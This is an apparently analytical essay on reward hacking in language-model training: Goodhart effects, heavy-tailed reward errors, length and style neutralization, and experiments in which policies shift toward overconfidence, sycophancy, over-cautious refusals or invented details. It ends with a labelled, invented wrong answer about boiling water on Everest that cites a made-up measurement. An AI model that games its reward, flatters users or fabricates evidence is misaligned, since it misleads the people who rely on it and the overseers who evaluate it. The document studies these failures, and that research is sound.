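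The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Before the repair, the proxy's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$, so the top answer scores about 5.02. Gao and colleagues show how a score $s$ of this kind divides between quality $Q$ and error $E$ when both have mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q + E = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

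Quality therefore accounts for a quarter of the top score before the repair and half of it afterwards.

| Average for the chosen answer | Before neutralization | After neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 5.02 | 3.55 |
| Quality | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Total error | 3.76 | 1.77 |
| Error from surface features | 2.51 | 0 |
| Error from content | 1.25 | 1.77 |

This table gives some support to both views. Total error falls by more than half and quality rises by 41%, but the error from content also rises by 41%. Selection among the same 100 draws now more strongly favors everything left in the score, good or bad. As with the rescaled reward in the previous section, this effect doesn't require the correlations that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

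Stronger optimization increases both the benefit of neutralization and the remaining error from content. The best of 10,000 draws lies 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a quality of 1.93 without neutralization and 2.72 with it. The advantage from neutralization has grown from 0.52 to 0.80, while the error from content has reached 2.72.

This result depends on content error being independent of quality, which is doubtful because an invented detail usually makes an answer worse. If the two have a correlation of −0.5 and the variances are unchanged, neutralization still helps, raising the quality of the best-of-100 answer from 0.72 to 1.25. But if content error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.8 with quality, the chosen answer is worse than average even before neutralization, at −0.77, and neutralization lowers it to −1.12. This happens because the score without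 surface features tends to fall as quality rises, and random variation in style had been weakening that harmful selection.

Neutralization therefore helps in this model if the score still rises with quality among the chatbot's own answers after style is removed. Raters probably meet this condition on most questions, but may not where a misconception is widespread, possibly including the boiling point of water.

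### Errors with heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs. Some distributions produce extreme values far more often. An error $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, and quality is still normally distributed. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 typically raises the largest error from around 10 to around 100, but raises the best quality only from 2.5 to 3.9. The top-scoring answer is almost always the one with the largest error, and because that error is independent of quality, the answer's quality is close to average.

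*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If error and quality are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers above a score threshold returns to the unoptimized level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

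A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In the power-law example, the error exceeds 1,000 in one of every million answers. A policy that raises that rate to one in a thousand gains about 2 points of average reward at a KL distance of only 0.006 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million in one of every million answers gains the same 2 points at a distance of 0.000013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed reward, there are always policies with arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL distance, but they add that training won't necessarily find them.

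Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without bound.

The benefit of neutralizing surface features under high optimization pressure therefore depends on which error is heavy-tailed. If the surface error is heavy-tailed and the content error is light-tailed, selection that would have been useless keeps improving quality after neutralization. If the content error is heavy-tailed, removing light-tailed surface errors may help at low pressure, but as pressure rises, quality eventually returns to its starting level with or without neutralization.

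Light tails seem the better assumption for false content that human raters judge directly. If a rater can only accept or reject an answer, any single fabrication can add only a limited error. A reward model's score usually has no fixed maximum, but the undeserved part should also have a light tail if it adds up from many small exaggerations. A heavy tail is more plausible where one trick breaks the scorer, such as a phrase that makes an automatic judge give an enormous score to whatever follows. Capping the score would prevent catastrophic Goodhart in that case, but it wouldn't distinguish true answers from false ones when both reach the cap.

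Light-tailed content errors don't by themselves guarantee that quality keeps improving under stronger selection, because error and quality are unlikely to be independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which raters, in effect, score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Under strong selection, the winner is nearly always a middling answer with a large error in its favor. They say its quality approaches 0, the average for all answers, but it actually approaches 1, the top of the middling range, because better answers need a smaller error to win. Either way, quality stops improving, however many answers the developer draws.

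Some evidence exists on the tails of real reward models, but only for two small, older ones. Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short chatbot replies looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original policy.

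These tests suggest light tails, but they measured the reward rather than its error. A sample of 16,000 ordinary replies would probably also miss an exploit that occurs once in a million. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light tails and independent errors also conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding two years earlier that quality did fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were not independent of quality. Answers with large errors may contain features that raise the score and lower quality.

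### How quality changes as pressure grows

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

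With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly optimization becomes harmful and is not the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart and link $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart. They chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

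Gao and colleagues didn't test neutralization, but their best-of-N formula illustrates what it could do. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, numbers invented for this example, quality peaks at 1.25 when the distance $d$ is 2.5. If a repair halves $\beta$, quality peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5. The repaired policy still declines after its peak, but it is better than the unrepaired one at every distance. A decline under strong optimization is therefore weak evidence that a repair has failed, and it has to be compared with the decline that would have happened without the repair.

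These curves have a more serious limitation as evidence about deceptive content, because the experiment defines true quality as the gold model's scores. If the people who trained the gold model tended to favor confident falsehoods, it would tend to score them highly, and a shift toward such falsehoods would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between what raters choose and what people want.

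Gao and colleagues also found no clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also derive a limit on the average quality gain $\Delta$ in a simplified model where the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution:

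$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted KL distance, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. A scaling law of the same form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit set by the data and risks overoptimization. More data raises the limit slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 10%. Neutralizing style doesn't add comparisons about content, so it presumably doesn't change the limit. It could still bring a policy closer to the limit by keeping the policy from using its KL distance on style.

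A decline also appears with a newer type of judge, a language model that states in words which of two stories is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train story-writing policies. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out set. One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy whose judge had received no special training ended at 542.

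On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. A repair that makes a judge more accurate on a fixed benchmark may therefore fail to improve the policy. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible for the difference. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

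### What a reward leaves out

A reward can increase with something worthless, such as padding, or leave out something valuable, such as an honest "I don't know". Neutralization addresses only the first problem. The theorems people might cite to show that finite neutralization must fail are mostly about the second problem.

Economists have long studied contracts that can't cover everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their reasoning to AI and concludes that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen when a robot's reward counts only some of the attributes a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another.

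They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If, in addition, an omitted attribute can fall far enough and sufficiently extreme states of the world are either impossible or undesirable, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, none can fall below zero, and the reward counts only the first two. Utility starts at 16 and can rise to 20 if the system reaches 5 of each along the way. But the reward is highest when the two rewarded attributes are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which brings utility down to about 14.1.

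This theorem covers only attributes that people value, so it doesn't show that neutralization gains nothing. Padding isn't one of those attributes, so a reward that stops counting it hasn't omitted anything the theorem covers. If the rewards before and after the repair both ignore honest uncertainty, both could eventually lead to bad outcomes, but the theorem doesn't establish which is better at a given level of optimization pressure. It also assumes that the robot optimizes a fixed reward without limit, whereas developers use KL penalties, stop training and revise their rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that outcomes improve for a while when the robot is rewarded for the attributes people currently care about most, provided that it doesn't waste resources. Updating the reward often enough can keep the improvement going.

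The theorem does apply to overcorrection. If a length penalty cancels the reward for useful explanations, they become another attribute the reward omits, and further optimization will tend to remove them.

Wang and Huang reach a more sweeping conclusion, that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium under any finite evaluation. They build on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity, for example. In Wang and Huang's version, a model divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and its behavior follows these weights:

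$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designers value dimension $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' aims that the model has already absorbed, drives the model's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than the designers want, and typically get less. The overall result is always worse than the best possible one.

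Some distortion therefore remains after any repair that leaves a dimension uncovered. But in the same model, repairs can help a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that designers value accuracy and honest uncertainty at 1 each and formatting at 0.1, while the evaluation rewards accuracy and formatting at 1 each and ignores uncertainty. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, let total effort be 100, and let the quality of each dimension be twice the square root of the effort spent on it.

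| | Formatting rewarded | Formatting neutralized | Best for the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on accuracy | 64.4 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Effort on honest uncertainty | 16.1 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
| Effort on formatting | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value to the designers | 25.0 | 26.9 | 28.4 |

Neutralizing formatting recovers 57% of the lost value. Most of the freed effort goes into accuracy, which already had more than its ideal share, and some goes into honest uncertainty, even though the evaluation still doesn't measure it. Pressure moves onto content here, and that improves the answers. They would get worse if the evaluation rewarded convincing fabrications instead of accuracy, but Wang and Huang's model can't represent that, because the designers value every dimension in it.

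Their claim about "any" finite evaluation also goes beyond their proof. They assume that an evaluation with fewer outputs than there are dimensions of quality must leave some dimensions out, and they argue that a single score loses the most information. But a single score can respond to every dimension. If it weighted them exactly as the designers do, so would the model, and the distortion would disappear. The proof needs a valued dimension that has no effect on the score, which is likely in practice but doesn't follow from the number of outputs.

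The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues' argument that compressing human aims into one number makes reward hacking inevitable. Their true objective also assigns each answer a single number. Compression does harm when it scores a bad answer at least as high as a good one, and whether it does depends on the particular reward.

Wang and Huang propose a way to look for such failures before deployment. Designers list the qualities they care about, estimate how much each one matters, and vary one quality of an answer at a time to see how the score changes. If adding an honest statement of uncertainty leaves the score unchanged, the reward omits something valuable, and removing more surface features won't add it.

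## What happened when length, formatting or tone was removed

A length penalty should make a chatbot's answers shorter without making them worse. To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained one chatbot with and without such a penalty, then measured its confidence, its accuracy and the length of its answers.

The chatbot was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the public benchmark RewardBench 2 when *One Bias After Another* tested it. The training algorithm, GRPO, drew four answers to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's score. They trained the chatbot four times at each penalty level, with a different random seed and 600 steps per run.

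They then asked each trained model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and a second language model compared the answer with the reference. In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated probability than a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last row gives the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after the user pushed back, a measure of sycophancy.

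| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At 8 points, Lamparth and colleagues found significant changes in confidence, accuracy and AUROC, which they classify as harmful relocation from length to confidence. Training without a penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused those changes, not reinforcement learning in general. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy didn't clearly change. The researchers suggest that sycophancy had little room to grow because the model already gave in to users so often, but the rate was 65% and could still have risen a lot.

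Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that increase. If the chatbot had only learned to sound more confident, it would still have answered 56% of the questions correctly. A shift of optimization pressure onto confidence therefore explains part of the change, but the lost accuracy needs a further explanation.

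### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

A lack of room to answer under the penalty seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in TriviaQA accuracy, because a trivia answer takes only a few words. At the strongest penalty, answers to ordinary prompts were 11% shorter than before training, while TriviaQA accuracy was down by more than a quarter. The stable MMLU score isn't evidence either way, since picking a letter takes even less room. But Lamparth and colleagues report answer lengths only for ordinary prompts, not for TriviaQA. Lack of room could still explain some of the drop if the unpenalized chatbot sometimes recalled related facts before answering and the penalized one had stopped doing so.

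During training, no answer could exceed 256 tokens. That limit applied to every run, so it can't explain why the penalized runs did worse. It probably did keep the unpenalized policy's answers shorter than the reward model would otherwise have made them.

Refusals might also explain the lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count them, but argue that they are an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers instead of judging their apparent quality. This argument is weak because a refusal doesn't match the reference answer either, so it would lower accuracy just as a wrong answer does. The rise in stated confidence is better evidence against refusals, since a chatbot that declines to answer is very unlikely to say it is 84% sure.

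Refusals did appear in a similar experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty of the same form to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using PPO and a different reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues traced the remaining reward hacking to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of the unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

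The clearest harm came from the penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, which made the reward actively favor brevity. Training without a penalty had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty brought them slightly below their original length, and the 8-point penalty shortened them by another 18 tokens. At 8 points, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter can overcome a reward deficit of 2.7 points, even though the Bradley–Terry formula would give the longer answer a 94% chance of winning without the penalty. At 4 points, which comes closest to neutralizing length, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.47 to 0.57 and includes the original 0.56. Lamparth and colleagues see this as an intermediate case that four runs are too few to settle.

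Even at 8 points, the interval for accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions would explain an error of only about 0.03 either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably. One or two very bad runs may have caused much of the average drop.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can make a chatbot both less accurate and slightly more confident, but weaker evidence that the rise in confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the policy relied more on stated confidence to earn reward, and that they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

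They also did not look for fabricated content, although their reward model would have rewarded it. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the Skywork model's scores with the preferences of a stronger AI judge. Ten of the 17 features they examined raised the score even though the judge preferred answers without them. One was triple spaces between words, but others were invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The policies could have exploited these features throughout the training runs, but it is unknown whether they did.

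### Two corrections under best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-64 selection to test two published corrections for length bias on answers from a 1-billion-parameter chatbot. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a pool of answers to many prompts, then subtracts it from the rewards. The other removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, as in *One Bias After Another*.

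On a pool of answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across the whole pool. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose essay requests get answers of about 400 words, which score around 6, and quick questions get answers of about 50 words, which score around 2. Among answers to the same prompt, length does not affect the score. The pooled curve still rises by 4 points over 350 words, because essays score higher than quick answers. Subtracting that curve from the scores gives a 300-word essay an advantage of about 1.1 points over an equally good 400-word essay, so the correction creates a bias towards short answers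 that the original scores did not have.

The table's correlations are between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare answers chosen with each correction against those chosen without it, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With direction removed | With curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted |
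|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Removing the direction weakened the correlation for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. Subtracting the curve improved the answers for two models, made them worse for two and had no clear effect for the fifth. Most of these differences are small. For the AllenAI model, removing the direction brought the correlation close to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table, so a reward that is neutral about length isn't necessarily better.

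On grade-school mathematics problems, where the answers are easy to check, removing the direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The entire gain came from the older DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models moved by more than 0.2 points. Subtracting the curve lowered the average to 61.2%, mainly because the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points.

Huang and colleagues got better results when they trained policies on rewards with the curve subtracted. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length-controlled win rates rose by between 7 and 9.5 points. The re-test doesn't refute those results, because it used a single untuned setting for the curve and a small chatbot, but it does show that the same correction can help with one reward model and hurt with another, even when the pooled statistic looks excellent.

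Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other off-target feature in these tests, so the losses could come from optimization pressure moving to such features or from overcorrection.

### What is left in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* also tested how well the developers' training against length bias had worked in the AllenAI and Skywork reward models. Each test item was a mathematics problem with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance until the correct answers were padded, and then chose them at a high rate. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

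This is overcorrection within a single feature rather than a shift of optimization pressure to another. It is also relevant to the GRPO experiment, where the penalty was added to a correction the Skywork developers had already made.

Reward models with little remaining bias toward length still give confidence an undeserved reward. The paper put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left the rest unchanged. When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also preferred the version without the hedge when comparing two versions of the same wrong answer.

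Removing a direction for hedging reduced the bias in all five models. After the removal, a reward model still preferred the direct version when it ranked the plain answers correctly, but it preferred the hedged version when it ranked them wrongly. So the removal left some information about uncertainty in place.

A second test shows how easily that information can disappear. It attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. For the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model based on Llama 8B, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removal at half strength left it at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation vanished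 in both models.

The paper reports that its corrections did little general damage. Removing length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing length, position and hedging together lowered it to the same figure. But the formal test treated any loss below 5 points as acceptable, and 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. The paper selected questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this only with harmful side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The paper also found that all five reward models favored or disfavored text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about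 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and the paper concludes that this bias is also hard to remove with a simple linear correction.

It is thus fairly easy to remove length, hedging and position in a list from a reward, but not agreement with the user, which changes what the answer claims. If a developer removes only the easy features, sycophancy will count for relatively more in the reward that remains. This fits the residual-channel view, but the paper tested only reward models and didn't train policies to see whether they became more sycophantic. The policies that Lamparth and colleagues trained didn't clearly do so.

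### ODIN and other training results

The most favorable early evidence comes from *ODIN*, the 2024 design with separate outputs for quality and length. On held-out comparisons, its quality score had a correlation of only −0.03 with length but still predicted 69.2% of raters' choices, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 300 prompts. To avoid rewarding length again, they plotted the best score each method reached at each average answer length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the two-output design beat the ordinary reward model under both training algorithms. Some of the ordinary runs used length penalties and capped rewards, so the two-output design also beat these simpler fixes.

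Human raters also preferred the policies trained with the two-output design. Eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts for each pair of policies. The paired policies wrote answers of similar average length, so the preference can't just reflect padding. But the students judged intent, clarity, relevance and brevity, and didn't check facts, so a persuasive false claim could have won as easily as a true one.

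There is a little evidence on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Vicuna scored 32.7% before training, about 33.8% with the ordinary reward model and about 34.6% with the two-output design. Removing length from the reward evidently didn't make the policies less truthful on this test, but the advantage over the ordinary reward model is under one point and is given without a margin of error. The two designs scored almost the same on the other benchmarks, and the ordinary reward model did slightly better on two of them at the longest answer length.

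Despite its near-zero correlation with length, the quality score still tended to favor the longer of two answers. It agreed with raters 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of all comparisons, so these figures imply that the quality score favored it in about 73%. The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary reward model. Some of this preference may be deserved, because longer answers often contain more, but the supposedly length-free score favored them more often than the raters did. As with the subtracted curve, a correlation across answers to many different prompts is a poor guide to choices between answers to the same prompt.

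Lamparth and colleagues report that later tests of the design were less encouraging. Bu and colleagues (2025) retrained it on different data and compared the resulting policy with one trained using an ordinary reward model. The two-output policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). Kim and colleagues (2026) found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for the two-output policy and 19.0% for the ordinary one. Their two-output policy did worse than the model it started from, which scored 17.0%, so that training run may have failed.

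Other corrections have helped in some cases and hurt in others. Shen and colleagues (2023) used a small model to absorb the length bias during fitting, then discarded that model. In their main setting, human judges preferred the resulting policy 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues' own method, which adds artificial comparison pairs to the training data, raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. When Bu and colleagues tested the older method of balancing training data by length, the policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, and in one summarization setting the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%.

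Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections. With five of them, quality declined in at least one setting, though two of those declines appeared in the reviewers' own best-of-64 tests. Another twelve were reported to improve policies, and the effect of the remaining 13 on policy quality wasn't isolated. These counts don't support the claim that neutralization gains nothing. But they probably overstate the benefits, because most of the gains were reported by the people who proposed the method, and because a judge that favors confident answers would score a policy as improved if optimization pressure had simply moved onto confidence.

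Almost none of this work measured what else changed. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did so in part, by tracking how often the selected answers refused harmless requests. At every number of samples, the refusal rate was between 0.1 and 0.7 points higher with their correction than without it. That increase is in the direction Miao and colleagues described, but it's tiny, and the policy Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same correction clearly improved.

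Image recognition provides a cleaner precedent for relocation. A classifier can learn to recognize an object partly from shortcuts, such as its background or objects that often appear beside it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues trained classifiers on images with more than one shortcut and corrected for only one. Lamparth and colleagues report that this made the classifiers rely more on the other shortcut than ordinary training did. The correction also narrowed the performance gap on images with neither shortcut. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, however, because a classifier only labels the images it receives, while a policy writes the answers that the reward model will score.

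### Corrected leaderboards

Like reward models, the judges on public leaderboards favor long, well-formatted answers. AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, has a length-controlled version that estimates the win rate at equal length. This control substantially reduces gains from verbosity, but it is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that told a single model to write answers of different lengths and changed nothing else. The model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29%.

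In 2024, Li and colleagues added their statistical control for length and Markdown to Chatbot Arena, where human visitors judge the responses. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B to third. Length had the largest effect, and headings, bold type and lists had only secondary effects.

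Small models fell and large ones rose, which is reassuring because larger models generally know more. But the control can remove only the features on its list. Each model also has recognizable habits of phrasing and tone, which visitors may like or dislike whether or not the answer is right.

*Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (2026) shows how much such habits can predict in a different dataset, made up of 1,625 human choices between two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model whose only input was which two AI systems had written the descriptions. It scored 65.5 on a scale where random guessing gets about 50. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same choices and given the descriptions, scored 66.5. Giving such a model the video and sound as well raised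 the score only to about 67.

Controlling for length barely affected this. On 310 pairs of descriptions that differed in length by less than 15%, the identity of the two systems still gave a score of 63.6. A simple word-count classifier could identify which system wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy, so a judge doesn't need to be told. On pairs where raters had chosen the system that usually loses, trained judges still chose the usual winner 59% to 80% of the time.

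Yang and colleagues also built a reward model similar to *ODIN*, with one output for length, one for the identity of the system and one for everything else. After training removed the last output's correlation with the other two, its score fell to 50.5, the level of guessing. Raters may have responded to little except style. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a system may also win often because it describes emotions more accurately, in which case removing its identity removes part of the quality. The dataset has only one rater per pair, and descriptions of emotions are harder to check than most chatbot answers, so the figures may not hold for chatbots.

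Even a perfectly corrected ranking would be weak evidence about training. A leaderboard compares finished models, and the correction is fitted to their existing answers. If none of those models sounded unusually confident, leaving tone out of the correction would hardly affect the ranking. But training a policy to maximize the corrected score would favor a confident tone, because headings and extra words would no longer raise the score.

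Such a policy could still exploit length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters give one extra point for a doubling of length when they asked for an essay, but only 0.2 when they asked a quick question. If the average is 0.6, the correction subtracts 0.6 points per doubling in both cases. The policy then gains 0.4 points by doubling the length of an essay or by halving its answer to a quick question. Its average length might not change, and an auditor who checked only the average would conclude that the correction had worked.

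The training results above are also limited because they correct a reward or its training data after raters have seen the original answers. A more direct experiment would first rewrite every answer in the same plain style, then have people rate the rewritten versions and train a policy on their ratings. Lamparth and colleagues' account of the 30 corrections doesn't suggest that any of them did this, so their survey leaves open whether people who see only plain text would reward accuracy more or turn to other cues, such as invented figures and sources.

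## How content itself can win approval for wrong answers

Even if a developer rewrote every answer in plain prose of equal length before raters saw it, without changing any claim, a false claim could still convince the raters.

After such a rewrite, a wrong answer to the question about Everest might read as follows. The example is invented.

> Water boils at about 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest. The boiling point falls by 1 °C for every 600 meters of altitude. The summit is 8,849 meters high, so water boils there about 15 °C below its sea-level boiling point. A climbing team measured 85.3 °C at the summit in 1996.

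The arithmetic is right, but the boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 300 meters, and the 1996 measurement is made up. A correct answer could use the same reasoning with the right rate and get about 70 °C. A rater who doesn't know the rate has no reason to prefer the correct answer, and may well choose the one that cites a measurement. Better rewriting can't help, because removing the false rate would mean correcting the content.

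### Channels that survive rewriting

An answer's content can win undeserved approval in several ways. The Everest answer combines three: invented evidence, unsupported precision and a consistent argument from a false premise.

| Channel | What convinces the rater | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | Three real trials in which a drug worked | The larger trials in which it failed |
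| Invented evidence | A measurement or quotation that supports the answer | A search for the source |
| Unsupported precision | "85.3 °C", which looks like the result of a measurement | Asking where the decimal came from |
| Claims that take too long to check | A reference to a detail deep inside a long document | More time than the rater has |
| Consistent argument from a false premise | Correct arithmetic with a wrong rate | Independent knowledge of the rate |
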